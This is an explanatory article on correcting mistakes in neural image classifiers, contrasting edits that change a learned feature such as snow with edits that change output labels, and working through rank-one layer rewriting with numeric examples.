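# Editing learned features versus outputs in neural image classifiers

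## How an image classifier gets from pixels to a class

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which perform a long series of simple arithmetic operations. The constants in these operations, called weights, are learned from labelled photographs. Researchers usually use ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training pictures in 1,000 classes, from dog breeds to fire trucks. A trained network often repeats the same kind of mistake, and its owner may want to correct it without training a new network. An output edit specifies the class that certain images should receive, while a feature edit specifies how the network should represent or use something in the image, such as snow or written text.

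An image classifier has a backbone, which is every layer except the last, and a head, which is the last layer. The backbone turns pixels into features, which are patterns in the network's internal numbers that respond to something in the image. The head turns the features into one score per class, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score.

### From pixels to activations

An ImageNet picture usually enters the network as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or about 150,000 numbers in total. Every layer takes in a set of numbers and outputs another set, called its activations.

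Each layer of a convolutional network holds many filters, which are small grids of weights. The layer slides each filter across its input and, at every position, multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the products. A filter might give a large result wherever a dark edge runs from left to right. *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2021) defines a layer as the convolution followed by batch normalisation, which rescales the results, and ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. The output is a grid with one number per filter at each position, and the next layer runs its own filters over that grid. Early filters cover a few pixels. Later ones combine the outputs of earlier ones, so they can respond to larger and more specific things, such as a wheel. The grid keeps the picture's spatial layout through most of the network,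 so the activations at its lower left mainly describe the lower left of the picture. At the end, a ResNet, one of the two convolutional designs in that study, averages the grid over all positions into a single list of numbers. The other design, VGG16, produces its list with two extra layers that connect every input to every output.

A vision transformer, as described in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), instead starts by cutting the picture into square patches. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, a 224 by 224 picture gives 14 × 14 = 196 of them. The network multiplies each patch's pixel values by a learned matrix to get a vector, which has 768 numbers in the smallest of the paper's three models. It then adds a second learned vector that marks the patch's position. At the front of the sequence, it puts one more vector, the class token, which belongs to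 no patch and starts out the same for every picture.

The 197 vectors pass through 12 layers, each with two steps. First, self-attention gives every vector a weighted mixture of information from all the others, with weights that the network computes from the vectors themselves. Then a small network processes each vector separately. Each step adds its result to the existing vectors. After the last layer, the head takes only the class token as input, so any information from the patches that the network uses must have reached that token by then. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes the token as holding global information "heuristically". The word is fair because the design does not guarantee this, and the token comes to hold the information through training because the head has no other input.

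Convolutional networks and vision transformers make different assumptions about images. A convolutional layer treats neighbouring pixels as related and applies the same filter everywhere. A transformer has to learn almost all spatial relations from data, and its attention can link opposite corners of the image in the first layer. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that transformers are a few percentage points less accurate than ResNets of similar size when both train on ImageNet alone, but that this disadvantage disappears with 14 to 300 million training images. The difference also affects how easily a concept can be edited. Snow at the bottom of a photo is fairly easy to locate in a convolutional grid, but in a transformer, attention may already have copied information about it into the vectors of other patches.

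### A concept as a direction

The backbone outputs one vector $f$ of $d$ numbers for each image. A concept is a thing or property that people can name in an image, like "snow" or "wheel". A network can represent snow with one of the $d$ numbers or spread it over hundreds of them. When it is spread out, the concept corresponds to a direction, a particular pattern of increases and decreases across the whole vector. Adding snow to a scene moves $f$ along that direction. The dot product of $f$ with the direction gives how far $f$ lies along it, which measures how much snow the network has detected.

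One simple way to find such a direction is to subtract averages:

$$v_{\text{snow}} = \text{mean } f \text{ of fire trucks in snow} \;-\; \text{mean } f \text{ of fire trucks elsewhere}$$

The fire truck, which both groups share, cancels out. Kim and Do (2025) build their snow direction this way in *Exploring and Leveraging Class Vectors for Classifier Editing*, but they first subtract from each group's average the one that the same network gave before training. The method's weakness is that any other difference between the two groups also ends up in the direction. Snowy photos, for example, tend to have flatter light and emptier streets.

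Treating a concept as a single direction is an approximation that often works, but no theorem guarantees it. One limitation Kim and Do list is that their method assumes well-structured representations, which a flat boundary can roughly separate by class. They say this assumption may fail when images within a class vary a lot or when labels are noisy.

### The head

The head is a single linear layer:

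$$z = Wf + b$$

Here $W$ is a table of weights with one row per class and one column per number in $f$, and $b$ holds one constant per class. The entry $z_k = w_k \cdot f + b_k$ is the logit of class $k$, its score. For the smallest vision transformer and the 1,000 ImageNet classes, $W$ has 1,000 × 768 = 768,000 weights. (While pre-training on a larger collection, Dosovitskiy and colleagues use a head with an extra hidden layer, and they swap it for a linear one afterwards.)

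Because the logits depend linearly on $f$, if snow moves $f$ by an amount $a$ along $v_{\text{snow}}$, the logit of each of the 1,000 classes $k$ changes by $a\,(w_k \cdot v_{\text{snow}})$. Some logits rise and others fall, depending on how well their rows of $W$ line up with the snow direction. The predicted class changes when a different logit becomes the largest.

As a toy example, let $f$ have two entries, "vehicle body" and "snow". Let the row for "bus" be (2, 0) and the row for "snowplow" be (1, 1.5), with both constants zero. A bus on a dry road gives $f$ = (2, 0), so "bus" scores 4 and "snowplow" scores 2. The same bus in snow gives $f$ = (2, 2). "Bus" still scores 4, but "snowplow" scores 2 + 3 = 5, so the classifier predicts "snowplow". The backbone describes the scene correctly in both cases, and the mistake comes from how the head uses the snow feature. Such a dependence of the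 predicted class on a concept in the image is called a prediction rule.

### Training and fine-tuning

Training sets the weights. It first uses the softmax function, $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, to convert the logits into probabilities, which are positive and sum to one. It then computes the cross-entropy loss, which is $-\log p_y$ for a picture with the correct label $y$. The loss is near 0 when the probability of the correct class is near 1, and grows without limit as that probability falls toward 0. In the toy example, the bus on the dry road gets a probability of 0.88 for "bus" and a loss of 0.13. In snow, the probability drops to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31.

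After each batch of pictures, the training procedure changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and it repeats this over many passes through the data. Santurkar and colleagues trained their ImageNet networks for 90 passes, in batches of 256 pictures for VGG16 and 512 for ResNet-50. After training, VGG16 classified 73.70% of test pictures correctly and ResNet-50 classified 75.77%.

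Fine-tuning continues training a network that has already been trained. It is used to give the network a new list of classes, which requires replacing the head, or to correct its behaviour on the old list with a few new labelled pictures. It may adjust all the weights or only some. Local fine-tuning changes one layer, and global fine-tuning changes that layer and all later ones. In every version, the training signal is a label. Fine-tuning on a photo of a bus in snow with the label "bus" lowers the loss on that photo, but the network may achieve this by ignoring snow, by treating snow as a sign of buses, or by raising the constant for "bus", which increases the "bus" score for every image.

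### How the data teach a shortcut

A spurious correlation is a link between a concept and a class that holds in the training data but does not define the class. For example, people photograph snowplows mostly in snow and buses mostly without it. According to Kim and Do, classifiers learn the rule "vehicle + snow → snowplow" because few other vehicles appear in snowy scenes, so they label buses in snow as snowplows. Kim and Do assert this in their introduction and give no count of how often it happens, so it is more useful as an illustration than as a measured error rate.

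Training with cross-entropy loss can make a classifier rely on snow to recognize snowplows. For one picture, the gradient of the loss with respect to the head's row for class $k$ is $(p_k - 1)f$ if $k$ is the correct class and $p_k f$ if it is not, and training moves the row in the opposite direction. Each photo of a snowplow in snow therefore raises the snowplow row's weight on the snow feature and lowers that weight in every other row. Photos of buses in snow would lower the snowplow row's weight, but if the training set has hardly any, little stops the weight from growing. The network could rely on the snowplow's blade instead, but snow fills half the picture and separates the training examples nearly as well.

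Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call such a rule a shortcut if it does well on standard benchmarks but fails under other conditions. They trained a small network to distinguish stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when they moved the shapes around, because it had learned location instead of shape. A test set drawn the same way as the training set has the same link between location and shape, so testing on it cannot show which of the two the network learned.

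Large photographic collections have the same problem. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) presents pictures of bird feeders with no hummingbird in them that four different ImageNet classifiers all label "hummingbird". Because different networks make the same error, the cause is most likely the training pictures. Hinns and Martens (2024), in *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables*, used an image generator to replace the water with grass in ImageNet photos of rowing boats. The predicted class changed for about 70% of the water regions they replaced. That figure probably somewhat overstates reliance on water, because the generator sometimes damaged other parts of the picture, including the faces of people in the boats.

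The same authors trained a small convolutional network on pictures of six human actions, with climbers always on natural rock in the training set and on indoor walls in the test set. Accuracy was 99.43% on the training pictures and 21.41% on the test pictures. Some of that gap may come from memorising the training pictures. The authors found more specific evidence that the network relied on the rock when they blurred one region at a time. Of the blurs that changed a "climbing" prediction, 46.2% were blurs of rock.

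Image classifiers can fail on unfamiliar pictures even without a misleading background. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rendered 3D models of familiar objects in random positions against a plain background. For a typical object, Inception-v3, a convolutional classifier of the time, was correct on only about 3% of the images. It easily recognized a school bus from the front but not one on its roof. Because no background feature caused these errors, an edit that changes how the network treats snow or grass would not fix them.

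### Changing weights or changing activations

To remove a shortcut from a trained network, one can edit either its weights or its activations. A weight edit permanently overwrites some of the stored weights. Every later picture passes through the changed weights, although the output may stay the same if those weights have little effect on that picture's activations. An activation edit leaves the weights unchanged and alters the activations while the network runs, for example by replacing $f$ with $f - a\,v_{\text{snow}}$ just before the head. Turning off the edit restores the original network.

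Kim and Do edit both activations and weights. Their activation edit can include a gate that measures how similar $f$ is to the average vector of the class they want to correct, and applies the shift only above a threshold. The gate requires extra computation for every image and a stored copy of that average. Their weight edit retrains a small part of the backbone until the backbone produces the shifted vectors itself.

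The line between the two is thinner than it looks. If the shift is the same for every picture and comes right before the head, then

$$W(f - a\,v_{\text{snow}}) + b = Wf + (b - a\,Wv_{\text{snow}})$$

and the edit equals a change of the constants in $b$, which are stored numbers like any other weight. It also lowers the scores of snow-loving classes on pictures taken in July. To act on snow only where there is snow, an edit has to depend on the picture, through a gate or through weights that respond to the snow direction.

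### Measuring an edit

Whether an edit worked takes at least three numbers. Errors corrected is the share of the relevant mistakes that disappear. Santurkar and colleagues compute it on pictures in which they have altered a concept, for instance by giving a road the texture of snow, and they keep only those that the network classified correctly before the alteration. With $N_{\text{pre}}$ mistakes before the edit and $N_{\text{post}}$ after it,

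$$\text{errors corrected} = \frac{N_{\text{pre}} - N_{\text{post}}}{N_{\text{pre}}}$$

An edit that reduces mistakes from 40 to 30 scores 25%, and one that increases them from 40 to 50 scores −25%. The score reflects only the net change, so an edit that fixes mistakes on 20 pictures and causes mistakes on 10 others in the same set scores the same as one that fixes 10 and causes none.

Side effects are changed predictions on images the edit was not meant to affect. How many are found depends on which images are checked. After an edit about snowy roads, Santurkar and colleagues check the 246 ImageNet test images that contain snow, including ski scenes, because harm is most likely there. Kim and Do report accuracy on all classes except the one they edited. Accuracy can understate side effects because it does not change when an image moves from one wrong class to another.

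Overall accuracy is the share of the ordinary test set that the network classifies correctly. Santurkar and colleagues discard any setting that lowers it by more than 0.25%. If that means percentage points, the limit is 125 of ImageNet's 50,000 test pictures. Each class has 50 test pictures, so an edit could make the network misclassify every picture in two classes and still pass.

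## What separates editing a feature from editing an output

Suppose a classifier labels buses in snow as snowplows, and its owner wants to correct it. She can collect photos of buses in snow and require the label "bus", which is an output edit. She can also require the network to treat a snowy road like a bare one, without mentioning buses, which is a feature edit. Either edit can change the backbone or the head, so one cannot identify the kind of edit from which weights changed.

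### The two definitions

An output edit starts from a list of pictures $x_i$ with a class $y_i$ for each. It succeeds on the list if every $y_i$ gets the highest logit:

$$\arg\max_k z_k(x_i) = y_i$$

A feature edit starts from a condition on how the network represents or uses a concept, and the condition names no class as the answer. Let $h(x)$ be the activations of some layer for picture $x$, and let $d$ be the concept's direction in that layer. Typical conditions are

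$$h(x') = h(x), \qquad d \cdot h(x) = 0 \ \text{ for every } x, \qquad w_k \cdot d = 0 \ \text{ for every class } k.$$

The condition $h(x') = h(x)$ requires the network to represent both images in an exemplar alike. The exemplar pairs an image $x$ with a copy $x'$ in which the concept is altered, such as a road covered in snow. The condition $d \cdot h(x) = 0$ removes the concept from the layer. The condition $w_k \cdot d = 0$ applies to the head and leaves the concept in the features, but no logit depends on it.

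Santurkar and colleagues used the same exemplar for both kinds of edit, an image of a police van on a road they had covered with snow texture. Fine-tuning on the image required the label "police van", but rewriting a layer so that snowy road produces the activations of plain road did not use the label. They also ask whether a network fine-tuned on cars with wooden wheels would recognize scooters and trucks with such wheels, which the labels do not determine.

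The words "as the answer" matter in the definition because some feature edits name a class. *Spurious Features Everywhere* proposes a correction called SpuFix, which splits the "hummingbird" logit into contributions from separate components. One component measures the bird feeder, and SpuFix sets its contribution to zero whenever it is positive. This is a feature edit because nobody specifies what class an empty feeder should get, but it changes only how the hummingbird class uses the feature.

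*Concept-SAE* (2025) is harder to classify as a feature edit or an output edit. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features, to score a vision model's activations for named concepts such as "beard". The experiment used celebrity photos that the model had assigned to the wrong sex. It raised the scores for "beard" and "Adam's apple" to 1 for men and lowered them to 0 for women, which corrected predictions for both sexes. Each edit changes concept scores, but choosing between 1 and 0 requires knowing the correct label, so the method is closer to an output edit.

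A request can also mention a concept and still be an output edit. In *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming*, Ropinski and Kranz (2026) had five large language models edit the weights of image classifiers. One task was to move a concept, such as a bird species, to another class. The language model received five pictures of the species labelled with the new class and 64 reference pictures whose predictions should stay the same, so it only had to make the classifier output the right labels.

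### Where the weights change

| | Change in the backbone | Change in the head |
|---|---|---|
| **Output edit** (specified by class labels) | Local fine-tuning: training one backbone layer on buses in snow labelled "bus" | Training only the head on the same labelled pictures |
| **Feature edit** (specified by a concept's representation or use) | Rewriting a layer so that snowy road produces the activations of plain road | Deleting the snow direction from every row of $W$ |

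Global fine-tuning from a backbone layer onward covers both columns. An activation edit can go in the column of the layer where it acts.

*Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* (2023) describes a feature edit in the head of a classifier built from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. Each row of the head is the vector CLIP produces from a phrase for one class, such as "a photo of a bus". The method needs no labelled pictures. It uses further phrases to estimate the directions of irrelevant attributes, then removes those directions from every row.

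Editors that start from labels often change the classifier's head, even when they are free to change other layers. Ropinski and Kranz let editors change any weight, though without gradients. GPT-6 Astra changed the final layer's weights in 291 of 292 runs, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 296 of 308. They edited the backbone in only 4 and 14 runs, respectively. Every request took the same form, so the editors themselves chose which layers to change.

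### A bus, a truck and a snowplow

Take a network with three features, (bus shape, truck shape, snow), and a head with all constants at zero and these rows:

$$w_{\text{bus}} = (3,0,0), \qquad w_{\text{truck}} = (0,3,0), \qquad w_{\text{snowplow}} = (1,1,4).$$

A bus on snow has features (1, 0, 1), so "snowplow" scores 1 + 4 = 5 and "bus" scores 3. A truck on snow has features (0, 1, 1) and scores 5 for "snowplow" and 3 for "truck". A real snowplow looks a little like both vehicles, so we give it the features (0.5, 0.5, 1). The table shows the predicted class after several edits, with its score and the score of the next-highest class.

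| Edit | Bus on snow | Truck on snow | Real snowplow |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | snowplow (5 to 3) | snowplow (5 to 3) | snowplow (5 to 1.5) |
| Snow weight of "bus" raised to 3 | bus (6 to 5) | snowplow (5 to 3) | snowplow (5 to 4.5) |
| Snow weight of "bus" raised to 6 | bus (9 to 5) | bus (6 to 5) | bus (7.5 to 5) |
| Snow feature set to 0 | bus (3 to 1) | truck (3 to 1) | bus and truck tied at 1.5, snowplow at 1 |
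| Snow feature cut to a quarter | bus (3 to 2) | truck (3 to 2) | snowplow (2 to 1.5) |

Raising the weight of the snow feature for the class "bus" is an output edit if the owner does it to get her photo labeled "bus". Any weight above 2 produces that label, but above 3.5 the network also starts to label real snowplows as buses, and above 5 it starts to label trucks on snow as buses as well. She can't detect these errors by checking only her photo, because it is labeled "bus" at both 3 and 6.

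Large networks show a similar overshoot. In Ropinski and Kranz's runs, the first change by Opus lowered accuracy on the full test set by about 10 percentage points, and Astra's first change lowered it by 5 to 10. Later changes recovered much of the loss, but the edited networks still ended 3 to 4 points below the originals, despite the 64 reference pictures.

Setting the snow feature to 0 corrects both the bus and the truck, although nobody mentioned trucks. It also makes the network misclassify the real snowplow, because the weights for the two shapes were too small to identify it without snow. Adjusting the other weights after the deletion can solve this. *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) does so for networks that first predict a list of named concepts and then compute the class from that list alone. Its "concept-level edit" deletes a concept from the list and estimates the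 weights that retraining without it would have produced. In the example, retraining could raise the snowplow class's weights for the two shapes to 2 each. The real snowplow would then win by 2 to 1.5, and the bus would still win by 3 to 2.

An output edit can do just as well if the owner knows which classes to include. Suppose she supplies photos of both buses and trucks in snow, and training raises the snow weight of both rows to 3. All three pictures then get the right class. Cutting the snow feature to a quarter gives the same predictions, because only differences between logits matter, and with either edit each unit of snow raises the "snowplow" logit by 1 more than the other two. The advantage of the feature edit is that it works even if she doesn't think of trucks.

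### When the two kinds coincide

At the last layer, changing the features and changing the head can be the same operation. Let $d$ be a direction of length 1. The part of $f$ along $d$ is $(d \cdot f)\,d$, and the head turns it into $(d \cdot f)\,Wd$, which equals $(Wd)d^\top f$. Removing that part therefore gives

$$W\big(f - (d \cdot f)\,d\big) = \big(W - (Wd)d^\top\big) f.$$

The left side removes snow from the representation, while the right side leaves the representation unchanged and stops the head from using snow. The two sides give the same logits for every picture. In the example, $d = (0,0,1)$ and the edit changes the snowplow row to (1, 1, 0).

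Adding a fixed vector $z$ to the last features only changes the constants, as with the snow shift before the head: $W(f + z) + b = Wf + (b + Wz)$. *Why Steering Works* (2026) describes the same equivalence for language models, where people often add a vector to the activations to change a model's behaviour. In the example, $z = (0,0,-1)$ lowers the constant of "snowplow" by 4, which is enough to correct the classification of a bus with a snow value of 1. With a snow value of 2, "snowplow" drops only from 9 to 5 and still beats "bus", whereas removing the snow direction would lower it to 1.

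Adding a fixed vector to the last features changes which pictures get the label "snowplow", just as a new $b$ would. Kim and Do, whose method adds such vectors, write that the shift leaves the network's decision boundaries unchanged. This is true of the head's boundaries between feature vectors, since $W$ and $b$ stay the same, but not of the boundaries between pictures. With their gate, the shift no longer equals one change of $b$ for all pictures, but it still moves the boundary for those that pass the gate.

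An output request can also produce a pure feature deletion. Ropinski and Kranz train some networks to be easier to edit, by simulating edits during training. In one kind of simulated edit, $d$ is the difference between the average features of the labelled pictures and those of the reference pictures, scaled to length 1. The formula deletes $d$ from the head. It then adds $\beta d$ to the row of the wanted class and subtracts $\beta d$ from the row of the old one, using the smallest $\beta \geq 0$ that puts the wanted class ahead by 1 on average. Now apply this to the example, with a bus on snow as the labelled picture and the same bus on a dry road, (1, 0, 0), as the reference. The difference is (0, 0, 1), which is the snow direction. After the deletion "bus" already leads by 3 to 1, so $\beta$ is 0. The owner asked for a label and got the deletion, which repairs the truck and loses the snowplow.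 (Opus's own edits were closer to the version of this formula without the deletion.)

At the last layer, editing a feature and editing outputs may produce identical weights, but the two requests specify different things. A list of labels specifies the predictions for the listed pictures and leaves the rest to the training procedure, whereas deleting a direction determines how every class responds to it, including classes the owner forgot.

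Training on labels is also a poor way to correct a network that gets the right answer by relying on the wrong concept. In *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) added an irrelevant pattern to some training pictures of one class in CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes. The trained network classified 100% of that class's test pictures correctly with the pattern and 94.42% without it. Fine-tuning on 20 pictures without the pattern widened the gap from 5.58 percentage points to 10.65. The network already labeled most such pictures correctly, so the loss was low and training on them did little to discourage use of the pattern.

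Conversely, a feature edit can meet its condition without changing any logit. ResNet-50 computes 2,048 features for 1,000 ImageNet classes, so the features can change in at least 1,048 independent directions without affecting the logits. A vision transformer with only 768 features may have no such direction. *Task Adaptation Through Guidance in Frozen Feature Upsampling* (2026) deliberately uses these directions. Its network computes scores for many positions in an image, and the features also determine how it mixes information between positions, so a feature change that has no effect through the head can still alter the final scores through the mixing.

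### What changes in earlier layers

In the backbone, the two identities no longer hold in general, because later layers are not linear. Suppose a unit in a later layer computes $\max(0, \text{wheel} - \text{snow})$, so that snow suppresses its response to wheels. A bus with both values at 1 gives 0, and so does a sleigh with 0 for wheels and 1 for snow. If the head gets only this number, no change to the head can separate the two pictures. Setting snow to 0 before the unit gives 1 for the bus and 0 for the sleigh, so an edit in the backbone can preserve information that would otherwise be lost by the last layer.

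It is also harder to tell what such an edit has done. The later layers might treat the road as bare and work out the vehicle as usual, or the edit might just push them toward "bus". In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), Shih, Winnicki and Darve separate these possibilities for language models. They trained a model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one, then altered the model's internal value for one written state without changing the visible text. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the altered state in 80% and 91% of cases, against about 2% for comparable edits in random directions. When they swapped the next move, the answer changed to match.

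By contrast, vectors that push a model toward a task, such as translating into Spanish, produced the wanted answers only at 77 and 26 times the size of the difference that normally occurs inside the two models tested. At the normal size they had little effect. The paper concludes that a successful push need not recreate the state the model would have reached on its own.

Testing an edit to an image classifier on different vehicles can show whether it acts on a feature or an output. Suppose the edit replaces "snowy road" with "bare road". If the later layers use the replacement, the classifier should label a bus "bus" and a truck "truck". If it labels both "bus", the edit has acted like an output edit, however the owner specified it.

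### The argument for editing features

The case for feature edits is that one edit can correct many classes, including classes for which nobody has supplied a picture. It depends on three premises:

1. Several classes share the feature.
2. Their mistakes come from how the network represents or uses that feature.
3. An editor can change the feature without changing others.

**Classes share features.** *Spurious Features Everywhere* gives the example of a "water jet" feature, which appears with both fireboats and fountains. Bird feeders have parts that mimic flowers, and the classifiers label bees on a feeder "hummingbird". Neural collapse can undo this sharing at the last layer. Near the end of training, the features of all pictures in a class gather around one average, and the averages of different classes spread out at equal angles. Kim and Do rely on this to argue that changing one class's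 features hardly affects the others. If the collapse were complete, the last layer's features would describe only the class, and buses and trucks would share no snow feature. It can't be complete for a bus that the network mistakes for a snowplow, since information about the snow must have reached the head. Still, the stronger the collapse, the stronger the reason to edit an earlier layer.

**The fault may not lie in the feature.** In the worked example, the snow feature is accurate, and the problem is its weight of 4 in the snowplow row. Deleting snow for all classes changes more than is needed to fix that. SpuFix is narrower because it changes one class's logit and removes only contributions above that class's average. This suits a concept like the feeder, which is fully visible in 15% of the hummingbird training pictures, but it would do little about snow if every snowplow picture had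 the same amount of it. In other cases no shared feature is at fault, as with Alcorn and colleagues' school bus on its roof. Relying on snow can also be correct. Santurkar and colleagues warn that their snow edit may be inappropriate if the dataset has classes that cannot be recognized without snow.

**The editor can isolate the feature.** This premise probably fails most often, and the damage is easy to miss. Yang and colleagues also tried P-ClArC, an older method that projects an unwanted direction out of the activations, on the CIFAR-10 network with the irrelevant pattern. The gap between pictures with and without the pattern fell from 5.58 points to 0.23, but accuracy on pictures of the affected class without the pattern fell from 94.42% to 16.89%. The pattern had appeared only in that class, so the direction probably contained much of what identified the class itself. Overall accuracy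 fell by less than 6 points because accuracy on the other nine classes mostly held up.

*Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* includes a calibration step in its method for CLIP to allow for expected errors in the estimated directions. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026) found that existing debiasing methods noticeably reduced performance on the main task, and that its own did not. If one method gives a poor result, another may still isolate the feature. On the same CIFAR-10 network, Yang and colleagues' rank-one edits, which change a layer's response to a single input direction, cut the gap to 0.12 points with 20 cleaned pictures and kept accuracy without the pattern at 94.30%. Each comparison comes from the developers of the method that performed better.

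## Rewriting how one layer treats a concept

The rank-one edits that Yang and colleagues made to the CIFAR-10 network come from a method for editing image generators, which are networks that turn random numbers into pictures. Bau, Liu and colleagues described the method in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020), and Santurkar and colleagues adapted it to classifiers a year later. Both versions change the weights of a single layer so that it responds to one concept as it would to another.

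### Turning domes into trees

Bau and colleagues worked with StyleGANv2, an image generator trained on 126,000 photos of churches. It draws imaginary churches, many with domes. To make it draw trees instead of domes, a user copies a tree from one generated picture, pastes it over a dome in another, and marks the domes in a few more pictures to show where the change should apply. The software then changes the weights of one layer, which takes about eight seconds. After that, the generator puts trees on top of churches, which none of its training photos showed.

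The replacement was only partly successful. In 10,000 generated pictures, the rank-one edit changed 48.65% of the dome pixels as intended, according to a separate network that labels pixels. Fine-tuning all the generator's weights on the same example changed only 10.16% and altered the rest of the picture about ten times as much, according to a standard score of how different two pictures look. Bau and colleagues also trained the one layer without restricting the change to rank one. This changed 41.32% of the dome pixels but altered the rest of the picture the most, about fifteen times as much as the rank-one edit. The rank-one restriction therefore protected the rest of the picture, which working in a single layer was not enough to do.

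The method can also change how two things in a picture relate. A generator of kitchen scenes had learned to draw bright reflections on tables when the wall had windows. Bau and colleagues used 15 pairs of scenes with and without windows to find a rank-one change to one layer that reversed this link, so that adding windows made the tables darker.

### A layer as a memory

The method treats a layer as a memory. The numbers that enter the layer at one position of its grid form a key $k$, and the numbers that the layer outputs in response form a value $v$. In the simplest case the layer only multiplies by a weight matrix, so $v = Wk$. If the keys $k_1, k_2, \dots$ have length 1 and are all at right angles to each other, the matrix

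$$W = \sum_i v_i k_i^\top$$

returns every value exactly, because $k_i^\top k_j = 0$ for any two different keys and the unwanted terms drop out. A matrix with $n$ columns has room for $n$ such pairs. Real keys overlap. Teuvo Kohonen observed in the 1970s that a matrix can then hold more than $n$ pairs approximately, if its weights minimise the total squared error $\sum_i \|v_i - Wk_i\|^2$.

Any linear layer in a trained network can be described as a set of key-value pairs, though nobody explicitly put them there. The keys are the layer's input activations on ordinary pictures, and the values are its outputs. This description is useful because similar things produce similar keys. Bau and colleagues took a key from one generated picture and found that it closely matched the keys at positions with similar content in other pictures. Changing the value for a dome in one picture can therefore change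 many other domes too.

A convolutional layer needs rearranging to fit this view. Each filter combines numbers from several neighbouring positions, so each input position contributes to several output positions. In a layer with 512 input features and 256 filters of size 3 × 3, a key has 512 numbers and its value is a 3 × 3 patch with 256 numbers at each position, or 2,304 in total. The patches of neighbouring keys overlap and add up, so the view works best where each patch is meaningful on its own. To find such layers, Bau and colleagues rendered patches in isolation and compared them with crops of the same size from complete pictures. Layers 6 to 11 of StyleGANv2 were the most suitable, and the dome edit changed the seventh convolution.

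### The smallest change that rewrites one entry

Let $k^*$ be the key whose value should change and $v^*$ the new value. The edited weights $W'$ must satisfy $W'k^* = v^*$, and they should otherwise change the layer's outputs as little as possible. With $\Delta = W' - W$, the total change over the ordinary keys is

$$\sum_i \|\Delta k_i\|^2, \qquad \text{which depends on the keys only through} \quad C = \sum_i k_i k_i^\top.$$

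$C$ is a square table that records how large each input feature tends to be on ordinary pictures and which features tend to occur together. To minimise the total change under the constraint, one introduces a Lagrange multiplier for each output and collects the multipliers in a column $\Lambda$. Setting the derivative to zero then gives $\Delta C = \Lambda k^{*\top}$, and so

$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k^*)^\top.$$

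The change is a column times a row, which makes it rank-one. Multiplying both sides by $k^*$ and using the constraint gives the column:

$$\Lambda = \frac{v^* - Wk^*}{k^{*\top}C^{-1}k^*}.$$

The row $C^{-1}k^*$ determines which inputs the edit affects, and the column $\Lambda$ determines what happens to them. For any other key $k$, the new output is

$$W'k = Wk + \frac{k^{*\top}C^{-1}k}{k^{*\top}C^{-1}k^*}\,(v^* - Wk^*).$$

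Every key thus gets the same change, scaled by a fraction that measures its resemblance to $k^*$. The fraction is 1 for $k^*$ itself and 0 for keys that are orthogonal to it after the rescaling by $C^{-1}$. Bau and colleagues point out that the row does not depend on the new value, so the edit acts on the same inputs whether the user wants trees or spires.

In practice a concept covers many positions, so there are many keys. Santurkar and colleagues replace $k^*$ in the row by a single vector $d$, the top eigenvector of the keys, which is the direction that captures the most of their combined squared length. Their update is

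$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}d)^\top.$$

With one key, $d$ points along that key and the two formulas agree. (Bau and colleagues use the letter $d$ for the whole product $C^{-1}k^*$.) With many different keys, a single direction usually cannot give each of them its exact value, so the edit produces the closest fit. Bau and colleagues therefore sometimes allow more directions. They used ten to turn domes into spires, which changed 92.03% of the dome pixels.

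### A worked example

Suppose a layer has two input features, "ground" and "white texture", and passes both through unchanged, so $W$ is the identity matrix $I$. A bare road has the key (1, 0) and a snowy road has the key (1, 1). The owner wants the layer to output (1, 0) for the snowy road, which is what it outputs for the bare one. Ground is common in the ordinary pictures and white texture is rarer, so let

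$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

There is only one key to change, so $d = (1,1)$ and $C^{-1}d = (0.25, 1)$. The dot product of this row with the key is 1.25. The output for the snowy road has to change by $(1,0) - (1,1) = (0,-1)$, which gives $\Lambda = (0,-1)/1.25 = (0,-0.8)$. The edited weights are

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0\\-0.8\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.25&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\-0.2&0.2\end{pmatrix}.$$

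The snowy road now gives (1, 0), as required. The bare road gives (1, −0.2) instead of (1, 0), so the edit has shifted the output for a common input by 0.2. If the owner ignores the statistics and uses $C = I$, the second row of $W'$ becomes (−0.5, 0.5). The snowy road still gives (1, 0), but the output for the bare road shifts by 0.5.

The table compares these edits with a cruder one that stops the layer from passing on white texture. The last column is the sum of the squared changes, with ground weighted four times as heavily as white texture, as in $C$.

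| Edit | Snowy road (1, 1) | Bare road (1, 0) | White texture alone (0, 1) | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Rank-one with the true $C$ | (1, 0) | (1, −0.2) | (0, 0.2) | 0.8 |
| Rank-one with $C = I$ | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5) | (0, 0.5) | 1.25 |
| White texture deleted | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 1 |

Using $C$ minimizes the total damage by shifting it from common inputs to rare ones. White texture on its own, as on a whitewashed wall, loses 0.8 with the true $C$ and 0.5 with $C = I$. Santurkar and colleagues compute $C$ from the whole test set, and doing so requires no labels. An owner who plans to use the classifier somewhere with long winters should probably compute $C$ from pictures taken there, because otherwise it will underestimate how common snow is.

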